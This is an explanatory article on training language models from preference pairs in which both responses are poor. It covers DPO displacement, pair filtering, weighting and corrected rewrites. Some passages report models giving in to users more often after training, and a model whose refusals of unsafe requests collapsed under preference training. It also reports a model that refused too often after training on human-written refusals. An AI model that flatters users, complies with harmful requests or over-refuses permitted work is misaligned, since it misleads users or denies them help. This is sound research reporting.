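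Training on the less bad response may not improve a model. Razin and colleagues gave models a statement and asked them to say in one word whether they agreed. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1%, and "Yes", the opposite of both answers, became much more likely. This happened even though they trained the model on only one prompt.

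Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" may make "Yes" more probable. A language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, and each word in its vocabulary has a list of the same length. The better the two lists match, the more probable the word. Training on this preference moves the model's representation in the direction given by subtracting the list for "Never" from the list for "No", and other words whose lists point in that direction also gain probability. "No" and "Never" share a negative meaning, so most of that meaning cancels in the subtraction, and what remains may match the list for "Yes" better than the list for "No".

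The train pair carries a similar risk. If A and B consisted only of "2 h 45 min" and "3 h 25 min", a model could learn that shorter times are better and answer 1 h 45 min. A's working gives the model something more useful to learn. Overshooting in the bold-section experiment is closely related to displacement, because in both cases the model moves along the difference between two responses and ends up beyond the chosen one. Whether that leads to a better or worse answer depends on the task.

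Displacement can be dangerous when the prompt is unsafe. Razin and colleagues used preference training to try to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful responses.

They trace the problem to pairs whose responses are too similar, and measure similarity with a score that uses the model's own representations:

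CHES = H(chosen) · H(rejected) − H(chosen) · H(chosen)

H(y) is the sum of the lists of numbers the model produces as it reads response y. The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Higher scores mean greater similarity. Removing the pairs with the highest scores largely prevented the loss of refusals. Responses E and F, on climbing aboard a moving train, differ only in a warning, so this filter might well remove them. Two failed responses from the same assistant may often be this similar.

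Developers also try to prevent displacement by adding an SFT term to the DPO loss, which keeps the chosen response likely. Razin and colleagues found that this worked less well than removing pairs whose two responses are similar. The SFT term is also the wrong remedy when both responses are bad, because it trains the assistant to copy the bad response that was chosen.

Displacement may also explain why the student in the delta learning study got worse when Geng and colleagues paired responses from the 72B Qwen model with those from the 32B or 14B model, although all of these models were strong. Both responses became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that this does more harm when both responses are much better than the student's own, because the student then unlearns good behavior. By the same reasoning, it should do less harm when both are worse than the student's own,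 although they didn't test this.

### Choosing the direction in advance

DPO leaves open whether the chosen response should become more or less likely. Anchored preference optimization (APO), a method from D'Oosterlinck and others, lets the developer decide. APO Zero makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. APO Down makes both less likely but lowers the probability of the rejected response more. APO Down suits cases where the model's own responses are already better than the chosen one.

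The choice between them depends on the assistant as well as the pair. If the assistant usually gets journey times right, APO Down fits the train pair, because A is worse than what the assistant already writes. If the assistant usually answers 3 h 25 min, A is still unacceptable to the user but better than the assistant's usual answer, so making A more likely could be a useful intermediate step. If both responses are unsafe, making both less likely is the sensible choice however weak the assistant is.

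KTO, another alternative to DPO, learns from single responses labeled desirable or undesirable. If a developer labels both train answers undesirable, training makes both less likely. Like separate verdicts on a labeling form, these labels don't record that A is better. APO Down, by contrast, can use both judgments from a two-step form.

However, these methods don't prevent the model from learning irrelevant differences. Blank and colleagues repeated their experiment with KTO, both versions of APO and three other methods. All six made the model give in to users at least as often as DPO did. The chosen responses came from Qwen3-32B, so the experiment doesn't show whether KTO or APO Down would handle two unacceptable responses better than DPO.

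## When does discarding such pairs give better results?

Training on pairs of weak or wrong responses can improve a model, but many developers delete pairs in which both responses are unacceptable. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia removed a pair from their 2025 dataset if even one of its three to five annotators marked "Neither response is valid". They carried this rule over from their 2024 dataset and describe it as a data-cleaning step rather than an experimental finding.

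### What a one-vote rule costs

This rule can remove many more pairs than any single annotator rejects. If each of n annotators independently rejects 5% of pairs, the share that at least one of them rejects is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is 14% for three annotators and 23% for five. If they all rejected the same pairs, the rule would remove only 5%, so the cost depends on how well annotators agree. A pair is also more likely to disappear simply because five people judged it instead of three.

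Under Nvidia's rule, the strictest annotator has the most influence over which pairs are discarded. The three scholars who worked with Sencar and colleagues chose "Both Fail" in 32.0%, 6.0% and 5.3% of the same comparisons. The rule would have removed at least 32% of those comparisons, and 39% if the scholars' verdicts were independent.

Wang and colleagues let one annotator who marks "neither" overrule all the others. For other disagreements, they keep only the three preferences that are closest together, so one annotator who ranks the responses the other way usually has no effect.

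Discarding 14% of a dataset is worthwhile if training on those pairs would have made the model worse. Existing experiments don't fully settle whether it would, because they identify poor pairs by numerical scores, mostly from other models, rather than by asking people whether both responses are unacceptable.

### Replacing low-scoring pairs with better ones

*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest effects. The researchers had 17 language models answer prompts and had one of them, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, score each response from 0 to 9. They then used DPO to train the same 8-billion-parameter model separately on three groups of pairs, in which the chosen response scored 8 or more, exactly 7, or 6 or less. The gap between chosen and rejected scores had a similar distribution in all three groups. Training on the highest-scoring group gave results 9.35 points better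 overall than training on the lowest-scoring group, and 17.1 points better on ArenaHard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts.

Factors besides response quality could have contributed. A low score for the better response may indicate a hard or confusing prompt, so the groups may differ in their prompts as well as their responses. A language model also assigned the scores, and language models judge ArenaHard and several of the other benchmarks. The scoring model and the judges could therefore favor the same style.

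A score of 6 doesn't mean a response is unacceptable, either. Another scoring prompt in the same study describes 6 and 7 as "Strong response with minor room for improvement". The low group probably mixes decent responses with unacceptable ones, and we can't tell which kind caused the difference.

The effect was also much smaller in a more realistic comparison. When He and colleagues added the high-score requirement to a dataset that already had moderate gaps between responses, the average rose from 42.60 to 43.96. Scores on LiveBench, whose questions have checkable answers, didn't change.

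Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, remove the difference in prompts. They gave each prompt five responses, which a reward model ranked as best, high, medium, low and worst, and built different pairs from the same prompts. They started from the same 8B model as He and colleagues. These are the results for 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback:

| Chosen and rejected responses | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU | IFEval |
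|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 12.7 | 76.8 | 62.1 | 74.3 |
| Low and worst | 25.8 | 79.3 | 61.4 | 76.5 |
| Medium and worst | 26.7 | 78.6 | 62.1 | 75.8 |
| High and worst | 30.9 | 79.5 | 63.7 | 77.0 |
| Best and worst | 36.5 | 80.4 | 64.8 | 77.4 |
| Best and high | 33.6 | 79.0 | 62.5 | 76.0 |

(On AlpacaEval 2, a language model compares the answers with those of a version of GPT-4. MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.)

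Improving the chosen response from low to best raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 10.7 points, while improving the rejected response from worst to high lowered it by only 2.9 points. But pairs of low and worst responses still produced a better model than no DPO on three of the four benchmarks in the table. "Low" means fourth out of five, so some of these responses may be acceptable.

The results were less encouraging on Open Assistant 2, a smaller dataset with 4,603 prompts. Training on pairs of low and worst responses raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.7 to 15.2 but cut the IFEval score from 74.3 to 66.5. Training on pairs of best and worst responses also lowered the IFEval score, to 72.3, so the poor quality of the chosen responses doesn't explain the whole drop.

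In the table, pairs with better chosen responses also have wider gaps between the two responses. Pan and colleagues therefore built more datasets from UltraFeedback to separate the two effects. When the gaps were similar, better chosen responses raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 8.7 points for large gaps and 7.1 points for small ones. When the chosen responses were identical, widening the gap added only 1.4 points in one comparison and 0.8 in the other.

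Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) reach a related conclusion from theory and experiments in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, finding that the training signal gets stronger as high-quality responses appear more often in the data.

These comparisons can help a developer decide which pairs to collect, but are less useful for deciding which to delete. The researchers replaced poor pairs with better ones, while a developer who deletes a pair gets nothing in its place.

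### Deleting pairs from a mixed dataset

Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, did test deletion. Their method, fDPO, compares each chosen response with what the assistant itself writes:

1. The developer trains a reward model on all the preference pairs.
2. Before each pass through the data, the assistant writes one new response to every remaining prompt.
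3. If the reward model scores the new response above the chosen one, the developer deletes the pair.
4. The assistant trains on the remaining pairs with DPO, and the cycle repeats.

The standard rises as the assistant improves. If the assistant usually answers 3 h 25 min to the train question, the method would probably keep the train pair at first, because the chosen answer, 2 h 45 min, is better than the assistant's own. Once the assistant usually answers 2 h 35 min, the method would delete the pair. The method tests whether a response is worse than the assistant's own, so it would delete an acceptable response if the assistant can do better, and keep an unacceptable one if the assistant does even worse.

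To test the method, Morimura and colleagues took Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and replaced 75% of the responses with ones from their own small model, which were of lower quality:

| | Helpfulness data, DPO | Helpfulness data, fDPO | Harmlessness data, DPO | Harmlessness data, fDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score from a separate reward model | 1.42 | 1.94 | 2.66 | 3.20 |
| Win rate against the starting model, with GPT-4o as judge | 54.3% | 62.8% | 89.1% | 94.4% |

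Two people also compared 50 responses from each dataset and preferred the fDPO model's in 66% of their helpfulness judgments and 60% of their harmlessness judgments. With only 100 judgments per dataset, the 60% result is weak evidence.

Results generally got worse when the researchers deleted fewer pairs by requiring the assistant's response to win by a margin before deletion. But the largest model they tested had 2.8 billion parameters and was weak even for its time. In one of their examples, after ordinary DPO, it advised the user to soak a wooden table in vinegar every year.

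*R.I.P* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses a different filter with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model wrote 64 responses to each of 20,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. A reward model picked the best as the chosen response and the worst as the rejected one. Yu and colleagues then deleted every prompt whose rejected response scored below the median, was shorter than the median, or trailed the chosen response's score by more than the median gap, which left 4,538 prompts.

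| Training data | Pairs | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, all pairs | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, filtered | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |
| HelpSteer2, all pairs | 10,161 | 25.2 | 26.8 | 37.1 |
| HelpSteer2, filtered | 5,081 | 34.6 | 35.0 | 39.5 |

The HelpSteer2 result is especially relevant because people, not a reward model, rated the responses in that Nvidia dataset. Removing half of the pairs improved all three scores. On WildChat, training on the filtered data also gave better results than training on unfiltered samples of any size the researchers tried, so the benefit didn't come simply from using less data.

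However, the filter ignores the quality of the chosen response, so it is not a test for both-bad pairs. If a model writes 63 terrible responses and one excellent one, the filter still deletes the prompt. The gap rule even favors some both-bad pairs, because the gap between two equally poor responses is small. Yu and colleagues intended the filter to find bad prompts, because they expected unclear requests to lead to poor and varied responses. As judged by two language models, it reduced the share of low-quality prompts from 22.9% to 8.9%.

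Some of the improvement may therefore come from deleting questions that no one could answer well. A both-bad pair with a clear prompt, such as the train question, might be more useful.

### Deleting pairs from a reward model's data

The case for deletion is weaker when the pairs train a reward model. fDPO trains its reward model on every pair and deletes poor pairs only from the assistant's training data. Morimura and colleagues also compared training on high-quality data with training on an equal mixture of high- and low-quality data. DPO did worse on the mixture, but an assistant trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model did about equally well on both.

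One plausible reason is that an assistant in reinforcement learning writes new responses and learns from their scores, so it never trains on the poor responses in the dataset. The test used a 160-million-parameter assistant and a reward model less than half that size, so we don't know whether larger models would behave the same way.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues from theory and experiments that when a developer trains an assistant on a reward model's scores, errors in the high-reward region matter most. This is a reason to prefer comparisons between good responses. In best-of-N sampling, for example, if the reward model correctly picks the best of 16 responses, the order of the other 15 makes no difference to the user. Ranking 2 h 45 min above 3 h 25 min therefore matters only when no better response is available.

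But a reward model also has to score bad responses below good ones, and pairs of bad responses can help it learn this. In the experiments by Pukdee and colleagues, adding low-scoring responses improved accuracy on safety data, while adding high-scoring ones reduced it. The argument in *Chasing the Tail* supports collecting new labels on good responses, but it doesn't show that deleting existing labels on bad ones would help.

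### The prompts that disappear

Deleting both-bad pairs removes the prompts on which the assistant fails most often. Suppose a developer has 1,000 prompts, and the assistant writes two responses to each. On 700 easy prompts, each response has a 90% chance of being acceptable. On 300 hard ones, the chance is 30%. On average, 7 easy prompts and 147 hard ones produce two unacceptable responses, and deleting those pairs changes the dataset considerably:

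| | All pairs | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 1,000 | 846 |
| Share of hard prompts | 30% | 18% |
| Share of responses that are acceptable | 72% | 85% |
| Share of pairs with at least one acceptable response | 85% | 100% |

Discarding these pairs makes the assistant look much better in the remaining data, even though it hasn't changed. A developer who uses those data to estimate its failure rate will underestimate it, and a model trained on them will get fewer hard prompts.

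The WildChat filter reduced the share of potentially unsafe prompts in the data from 12.27% to 0.00%. Yu and colleagues counted a prompt as potentially unsafe if a strong model declined to answer it in any of several attempts. Responses to such prompts are typically short and low-scoring, so the filter's rules on score and length remove nearly all of them. But a short refusal may be the right response to a dangerous request. The filter can therefore delete acceptable responses along with bad ones, and leave a model with no examples of when to refuse.

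The benchmarks in that study measure general helpfulness, so they wouldn't reveal a loss of this kind. Yu and colleagues suggest that deleting unsafe prompts might make a model safer, but they recommend safety tests to check this. They also note that prompts with large gaps between responses often concern coding and other technical subjects and are "not necessarily low-quality". A developer who wants a better coding assistant should check how many coding prompts a filter removes.

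### Alternatives to deletion

A developer can give a both-bad pair less weight instead of deleting it. If w is the weight of each pair, the total loss is

total loss = sum of (w × loss on the pair)

A weight of w = 1 keeps the pair as usual, and w = 0 deletes it. One option is to set w to the share of annotators who found at least one response acceptable. If one of five annotators marks "neither", the pair would get a weight of 0.8, whereas Nvidia's rule gives it 0. This would give the strictest annotator less influence, but none of these studies tested it.

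Some researchers weight pairs by the gap between the two responses' scores, as He and colleagues mention. That wouldn't solve this problem, because the gap doesn't show whether either response is acceptable. In the train pair, Response A is much better than Response B, so the pair would receive a high weight even though both responses are unacceptable.

Filters based on the score gap have the same limitation. He and colleagues got the best results from pairs whose scores differed by 2 or 3 points. Their average result was 1.29 points higher than with a difference of 1, and 5.42 points higher than with a difference of 4 or more. They suggest that pairs with small differences are noisy and pairs with large differences are too easy. But this filter treats a pair scored 3 and 1 the same as a pair scored 9 and 7.

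*P²-DPO* (2026), a method for reducing hallucination, filters pairs by a different gap, the one between the starting model's probabilities for the two responses. It keeps the middle 95% of pairs, which removes those that are unusually easy or hard for the model to learn from. It also requires both responses to be fluent, but a fluent response can still be wrong.

If a poor prompt caused both failures, the developer could improve the prompt. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) argues that better instructions raise the quality of the rejected response as well as the chosen one. This narrows the gap between them, which makes the pair more informative for DPO. For example, a developer could add the missing arrival time to a question about a train journey. But real users will keep forgetting the arrival time, so the assistant also needs to train on the original prompt to learn to ask for it.

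A developer can use both-bad pairs to find an assistant's weaknesses without training on them. In the example with 1,000 prompts, 49% of hard prompts and 1% of easy ones produced two unacceptable responses. By recording these rates by topic, the developer could see which topics need better data. The discarded prompts could also form a test set for later versions of the assistant.

The assistant failed twice on each of the 154 prompts in such a test set, but some of those failures were due to chance. If the same assistant tried again, it would give an acceptable response to about 33% of the prompts without having improved. The developer should therefore have the old assistant answer the prompts again and compare the new assistant's score with that score instead of with zero.

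### Why weak pairs helped in other experiments

Geng and colleagues improved a model by training it on pairs from weaker models, and they mostly compared the result with the model without that training. He and colleagues got much better results from high-scoring pairs than from low-scoring ones. These findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Pan and colleagues made both comparisons in one study, and on most benchmarks, training on low-scoring pairs was better than not training on them but worse than training on high-scoring pairs.

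The contrast probably has more to do with how the chosen responses compare with what the student already writes. Differences in the student's strength can't explain it, since all three teams' main experiments started from the same 8B Tülu 3 model. He and colleagues gave this model's own responses an average score of 6.69, so the chosen responses in their low group, which scored 6 or less, were below its average. Geng and colleagues also found smaller gains when the chosen responses came from a model much weaker than the student. The success of fDPO fits this explanation too. But no experiment trained a weak and a strong student on the same poor pairs to see whether only the weak one benefits.

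Pan and colleagues argue that a model is unlikely to become much better than its chosen responses. They also derive a formula for the result of DPO when chosen and rejected responses come from separate sources, and it allows more improvement than this argument suggests:

π_DPO(y) ∝ (π_chosen(y) / π_rejected(y))^(1/β) × π_ref(y)

Here π_chosen(y) and π_rejected(y) are the probabilities of a response y in the two sources. What matters is how much more often a response appears among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. The shares in the first three rows below are invented, β is 1, and the last row follows from the formula:

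| | Correct answer (2 h 35 min) | Response A (2 h 45 min) | Response B (3 h 25 min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that writes the chosen responses | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Model that writes the rejected responses | 5% | 35% | 60% |
| Student before training | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Student after training | 60% | 35% | 5% |

The student ends up correct 60% of the time, although the model that wrote the chosen responses was correct only 20% of the time. The correct answer gains most because it is four times as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones.

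If every pair contains two wrong answers, the correct answer has a share of zero in both sources. The ratio is then zero divided by zero, so the formula can't predict what happens to the correct answer. Data from weak models differ in an important way because they include some correct answers.

Training only on bad responses can make a good response more or less common, depending on how the model generalizes, because training on some responses changes the parameters that produce all the others. Pan and colleagues also state a theorem that DPO can't change the probability of a good response that never appears in the data, but this can't be true of language models in general. The models that Yao and colleagues trained only on wrong answers gave more correct ones afterwards. In an experiment by Razin and colleagues, training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" made "Yes" more likely.

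The studies also disagree about whether very good chosen responses are worth obtaining. Geng and colleagues found little further benefit once the chosen responses came from a model about as good as the student, while Pan and colleagues found that results kept improving up to the best responses. The choice of benchmarks may explain part of the disagreement, since Geng and colleagues averaged 11 benchmarks and Pan and colleagues emphasized AlpacaEval 2. In the UltraFeedback experiment, replacing low-scoring chosen responses with the best ones added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 but only 1.1 on the GSM8K mathematics problems, where the low-scoring pairs had already produced most of the improvement.

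Label noise is another possible explanation, and it could also account for the conflicting advice about gaps. Yao and colleagues got good results from the tenth of wrong-answer pairs with the largest gaps, while He and colleagues found moderate gaps best. GPT-4o often misjudged which answer was less wrong, so Yao and colleagues may have needed large gaps to get reliable labels. When labels are reliable anyway, a large gap may only make the pair too easy. He and colleagues suspect that low-scoring pairs amplify noise, but they didn't measure how often the labels on those pairs were wrong. A developer can check for noise by having several annotators compare the same both-bad pairs. If they usually agree on which response is less bad, noise is a poor reason to delete the pairs.

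## When is it worth rewriting a poor response?

Whether a developer keeps the train pair or discards it, the training data contain no correct answer to the question. An annotator can supply one by correcting the sum in Response A from 2 h 45 min to 2 h 35 min. The corrected version matches Response C from the earlier example, which gives the right time with clear working. But rewriting a response takes more effort than judging the pair, and sometimes a developer can get a correct answer with less work.

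### What a corrected response adds

The order is now C over A over B, which yields three preference pairs instead of one. In the simple reward model with a weight w₁ for showing working and a weight w₂ for being correct, the pairs have these differences in score:

| Pair | Difference in score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | w₁ | Bad with bad |
| C over A | w₂ | Good with bad |
| C over B | w₁ + w₂ | Good with bad |

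Ranking C over A raises w₂, which the original pair does not do. The third pair adds little, because its order follows from the other two.

Such comparisons matter because a Bradley–Terry reward model may put a smaller score gap between a perfect response and a bad one than between two bad ones (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report*).

Response C can also serve as an SFT example, which neither A nor B should.

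Recording which response is better still helps a developer who plans to rewrite, because it tells the editor where to start. Response A needs one number changed. Response B shows no working, so correcting its total would give the user an answer that is right but hard to check. If the form had only a "both bad" button, the editor would have to compare the two responses again.

A careless rewrite can do more damage than a careless label. Suppose the annotator tries to correct A but changes its answer to 2 h 55 min, which is further from the truth than the original. If the developer assumes that an edited response is always better than the original, the new answer becomes the chosen response in two pairs and also an SFT example.

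### How developers organize the editing

When Meta collected preference data for its Llama 3 models in 2024, it let annotators edit the response they had chosen, which gave the ranking edited, chosen, rejected. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) remark in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that this process seems intended to produce a larger difference in quality rather than a small edit.

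Annotators at the Chinese company Baichuan ranked several responses to each prompt, and if even the best one missed the company's standard, they had to edit it. For preference data, annotators also scored each response for helpfulness, fluency and safety, and noted any factual or logical errors so an editor could see what to fix. If every response to a prompt scored low, the prompt went to editing. Lin and colleagues report gains of 17% to 28% in user experience for the company's model, but those gains come from the whole training process, so we can't tell how much the edits contributed.

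*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, March 2025) describes Nvidia's dataset of feedback and edits, a companion to the preference dataset from the earlier sections. More than 7,000 annotators from over 80 countries contributed to it. At least three people wrote feedback on each response, and a separate group then edited the response to fit the feedback. The training data contain feedback on 81,642 responses and edits of 14,461.

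The team did not send a response to the editors if most annotators called it "not helpful", because it would need a complete rewrite. A "slightly helpful" response (2 out of 5) could still go to an editor. Under Nvidia's standard, therefore, only some both-bad pairs contain a response worth editing, and the edited set provides little information about the rest.

Early in the project, many editors ignored the feedback and changed what they thought needed changing. The researchers inspected these disagreements and found that the feedback writers were right much more often. They attribute this to incentives, since admitting that a response has a serious fault creates more work for an editor but not for a feedback writer. The bad edits were on average 122 characters shorter than the originals, which fits this explanation because deleting text is easier than writing it.

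The team had the tasks redone, then used both the good and bad edits to build preference pairs. For 3,274 responses, they built two kinds of pair, with the good edit preferred to the bad edit in one and to the unchanged original in the other. They needed the second kind because a model trained with SFT on the edits returned the response unchanged about 30% of the time. Human editors preserve most of a response, so a model can achieve a low SFT loss just by copying. After reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on these pairs, the model stopped returning responses unchanged.

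Both pairs for a response contain the same good edit, so they aren't independent evidence. Wang and colleagues put both pairs in the same training step so that the reward model would not overfit by seeing the good edit again later. This slightly improved its accuracy on held-out data. The three pairs from the train question should share a training step for the same reason.

The trained editor and a model that writes feedback improved other models' answers. They raised Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, from 62.4 to 74.8. A stronger model gained only 2 points, from 85.0 to 87.0, which is close to the margin of error.

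Edited responses also worked well for SFT. After training on about 22,000 of them, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from 18.3 to 55.5 on Arena Hard. But a 70B model wrote the original responses, so a good part of the gain may come from imitating a stronger model. The 8B model's answers also became more than twice as long.

### A small correction or a fresh answer

Suppose an expert writes a new answer instead of correcting A. The new answer also shows its working, but it is twice as long and much friendlier. If the reward model has a weight w₂ for correctness and w₃ for length and friendliness, the new answer's reward differs from A's by w₂ + w₃. The model can then fit the label "the new answer is better" by rewarding either correctness or long, friendly answers. It can't fit the label for a corrected version of A by rewarding length and friendliness, because only the total has changed.

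D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested this idea with a method they call CLAIR, for Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the student, answered 32,000 prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo revised each answer, changing as little as possible while making it clearer, more correct and more engaging. The revision became the chosen response and the original the rejected one. For comparison, the researchers built three other datasets on the same prompts:

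| Chosen response | Rejected response | Shared vocabulary | Characters to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo's revision of the student's answer | Student's answer | 43% | 1,108 |
| Better of two student answers | Other student answer | 39% | 1,258 |
| Better of two answers from other models | Other answer | 18% | 1,203 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own fresh answer | Student's answer | 24% | 1,607 |

(Shared vocabulary is the number of distinct tokens that both responses contain, divided by the number that either contains. The last column counts the single-character changes needed to turn one response into the other.)

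The revisions produced the best model. Trained on them with anchored preference optimization, the student improved by 7.65% on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions, which closed 45% of its gap to GPT-4 Turbo. The last row is an especially useful comparison because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen responses in that dataset too. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues conclude that the gain came mainly from the small contrast within each pair, rather than from a stronger model writing the chosen responses. They also found that training on high-quality responses can make a model worse if the two responses in each pair differ in many uncontrolled ways.

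These revisions were not very small, however. They shared less than half of their vocabulary with the originals, which is only slightly more than two answers from the same student shared with each other. In one example, GPT-4 Turbo corrected the student's count of Paris restaurants in a table, but it also added a remark about Paris as a culinary capital and removed the student's closing question. A reward model trained on that pair could learn to favor the remark as well as the correct count. The experiment also used ordinary student answers, many of which were probably acceptable, so it supports small edits in general rather than edits of failed responses in particular.

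Human edits can also introduce a length bias. In Nvidia's data, edits lengthened answers to coding prompts by an average of 782 characters, or about a third. Much of the added text was probably useful, such as comments and code for unusual cases, but a reward model trained on the edits could still learn to prefer longer code. Edits to general answers added only 34 characters on average.

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, show how much a reward model can learn from edits, and how an editor's identity can affect it. They used 1,282 paragraphs by language models, each edited by a professional writer, and treated the edited version as better. They then tested their best reward model on other people's judgments of writing, next to a commercial tool that only detects AI-written text:

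| Test pairs | Reward model trained on edits | AI-text detector |
|---|---|---|
| Human writing and AI imitations | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| AI drafts and edited versions | 72.6% | 56.5% |
| Two human-written passages | 67.3% | 47.3% |
| Two AI responses, judged by Chatbot Arena voters | 51.0% | 48.4% |

The detector does as well as the reward model in the first row, so the reward model could have achieved that result just by recognizing a human author. The second and third rows are better evidence that it learned something about quality. When the researchers applied an expert's edits one at a time, the reward model's median score rose by 0.2 on a ten-point scale with each edit, although its training data included no half-edited paragraphs. But the reward model did no better than chance at predicting the public's votes, so a developer should choose editors whose taste matches that of the assistant's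 users.

In a footnote, Chakrabarty and colleagues say that making annotators choose between two undesirable outputs doesn't improve alignment. Yao and colleagues' experiments on wrong answers contradict this as a general rule. The concern may still be reasonable for prose, where nobody can measure how close a paragraph is to correct.

### When the model would never have written the answer

A fresh answer may also be one that the assistant is very unlikely to write. The *Index SLM Technical Report* gives this as the reason why training on human-written refusals made a model refuse too often and forget other skills. Those refusals had high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model:

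perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

If a model gives each token of a 20-token refusal a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and the chance of writing the refusal word for word is about one in a million. If it gives each token of another 20-token refusal a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10 and the chance is one in 10²⁰. Training has to change the model much more to make the second refusal likely, and the change affects other responses too.

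The developers also got refusals from the model itself by telling it to refuse in a system prompt (a hidden instruction). These refusals avoided both side effects, though the developers give no figures for either method. Their finding concerns refusals, but the explanation would also apply to an expert's essay on railway timetables. By contrast, correcting one number in the assistant's own answer leaves nearly all of the answer's tokens as probable as before.

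A drawback of small corrections is that they leave C nearly identical to A, and Razin and colleagues found that DPO can make both responses less likely when they are very similar. Because C is a good response, a developer can safely add an SFT term that keeps it likely. Another option is APO Zero, which gave the best results with CLAIR. Similar pairs therefore need not be a problem if the training method controls how the probability of each response changes.

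### Too many easy comparisons

One good response can beat many poor ones, so rewriting can quickly fill a dataset with obvious comparisons. This happened when Petukhova and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, trained reward models to judge how a tutor responds to a student's mistake. They had Claude Sonnet 4 improve weak tutor responses and make good ones worse. Pairing factually wrong or otherwise poor responses with all the better ones produced 52,540 pairs, while all their other generated pairs totaled 10,492.

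The training set includes a random 854 of the pairs that compare a plainly poor response with a better one, about as many as in each of the larger groups. If all such pairs had been kept, they would have made up five out of six pairs in the set. A reward model learns to separate them early, and after that they contribute little. Training on thousands more would leave less room for comparisons that require judgment, such as whether a hint addresses the student's actual misunderstanding.

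Targeted edits produced the most helpful pairs. A small reward model trained on 2,979 pairs based on existing human ratings reached 68% accuracy on human preferences. Adding 833 pairs in which the better response had been edited to identify and locate the student's mistake raised accuracy to 74%. Adding all 11,346 generated pairs raised it to only 69%.

The gain is less certain than it looks. The same edits improved two other models by at most one point. The researchers also tried each group of edits in turn and compared the results, which ranged from 67% to 74%, on a test set of only 414 pairs, so the best result probably includes some luck.

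For the train question, a developer can keep the pairs C over A and A over B and leave out C over B. If annotators have rejected ten answers to one prompt, the corrected response should be paired with those that came closest to being acceptable rather than with all ten.

### Whether the editor can find the fault

An annotator who can tell that one proof is better than another may be unable to fix either. Lin and colleagues consider it "unrealistic and uneconomical" to expect annotators always to write good responses to tasks that require expertise or creativity. They send prompts to specialized annotators by topic. Nvidia likewise required annotators for science and coding tasks to have relevant qualifications, such as a degree or experience as a software engineer.

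The bad edits in Nvidia's data show that people can miss faults even when someone has described them. But it is hard to tell whether the editors lacked the expertise to notice the faults or had an incentive to ignore them. A clearer test would give the same faulty answers to specialists and generalists, pay both by the hour, and have other specialists check the corrections. Until a developer has run such a test, annotators should be able to pass a prompt to someone else instead of editing the response.

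Critiques from a language model can help annotators edit responses. Baichuan gave its annotators these critiques to make editing faster and better. Nvidia banned its annotators from using language models, which keeps the edits human but rules out such critiques.

Models can also write the whole revision. Two people checked samples of Petukhova and Kochmar's generated pairs and agreed with 97% and 92% of the rankings. When the Claude model that generated the pairs had to choose between existing tutor responses, it matched human preferences at most 66% of the time. The second test was harder, because many of the existing responses were close in quality, while some of the generated ones were deliberately bad. Still, it makes sense that a model can improve a response in a specified way more reliably than it can rank two flawed ones. Petukhova and Kochmar warn that relying on a single model may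 spread its style through the data.

A model that edits without good feedback may simply write more. Nvidia's researchers compared several ways to edit the answers of one 70B model:

| Method | Arena Hard (difficult prompts) | AlpacaEval 2 (easier prompts) | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 85.0 | 57.6 | 2,200 |
| The model gives itself feedback and edits | 84.6 | 64.6 | 3,587 |
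| Trained editor without feedback | 84.5 | 67.4 | 2,534 |
| Trained feedback model and trained editor | 87.0 | 62.8 | 2,614 |

Every kind of editing improved answers to easier prompts. On difficult prompts, only the method with trained feedback scored above the unedited answers, and the differences were small. Both-bad pairs are more likely to come from difficult prompts, where a model's unaided edits are least useful. The editor's size also matters. Using 8B models for the feedback and edits lowered an 8B assistant's Arena Hard score from 18.3 to 15.8, while using 70B models raised it to 34.0. An assistant that has failed twice is therefore probably not a good choice to repair its own work without help.

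### What a rewrite costs, and what else would work

Chakrabarty and colleagues paid professional writers $100 to rank ten sets of three paragraphs, or $10 per set. A developer could buy only about 1,000 of these rankings for the price of having GPT-4o score the whole Tülu 3 preference dataset. Rewriting a paragraph should cost more than ranking a set, since the experts who edited Chakrabarty and colleagues' training data made about eight changes to each paragraph. At least four people worked on each edited response in Nvidia's process, counting those who wrote feedback.

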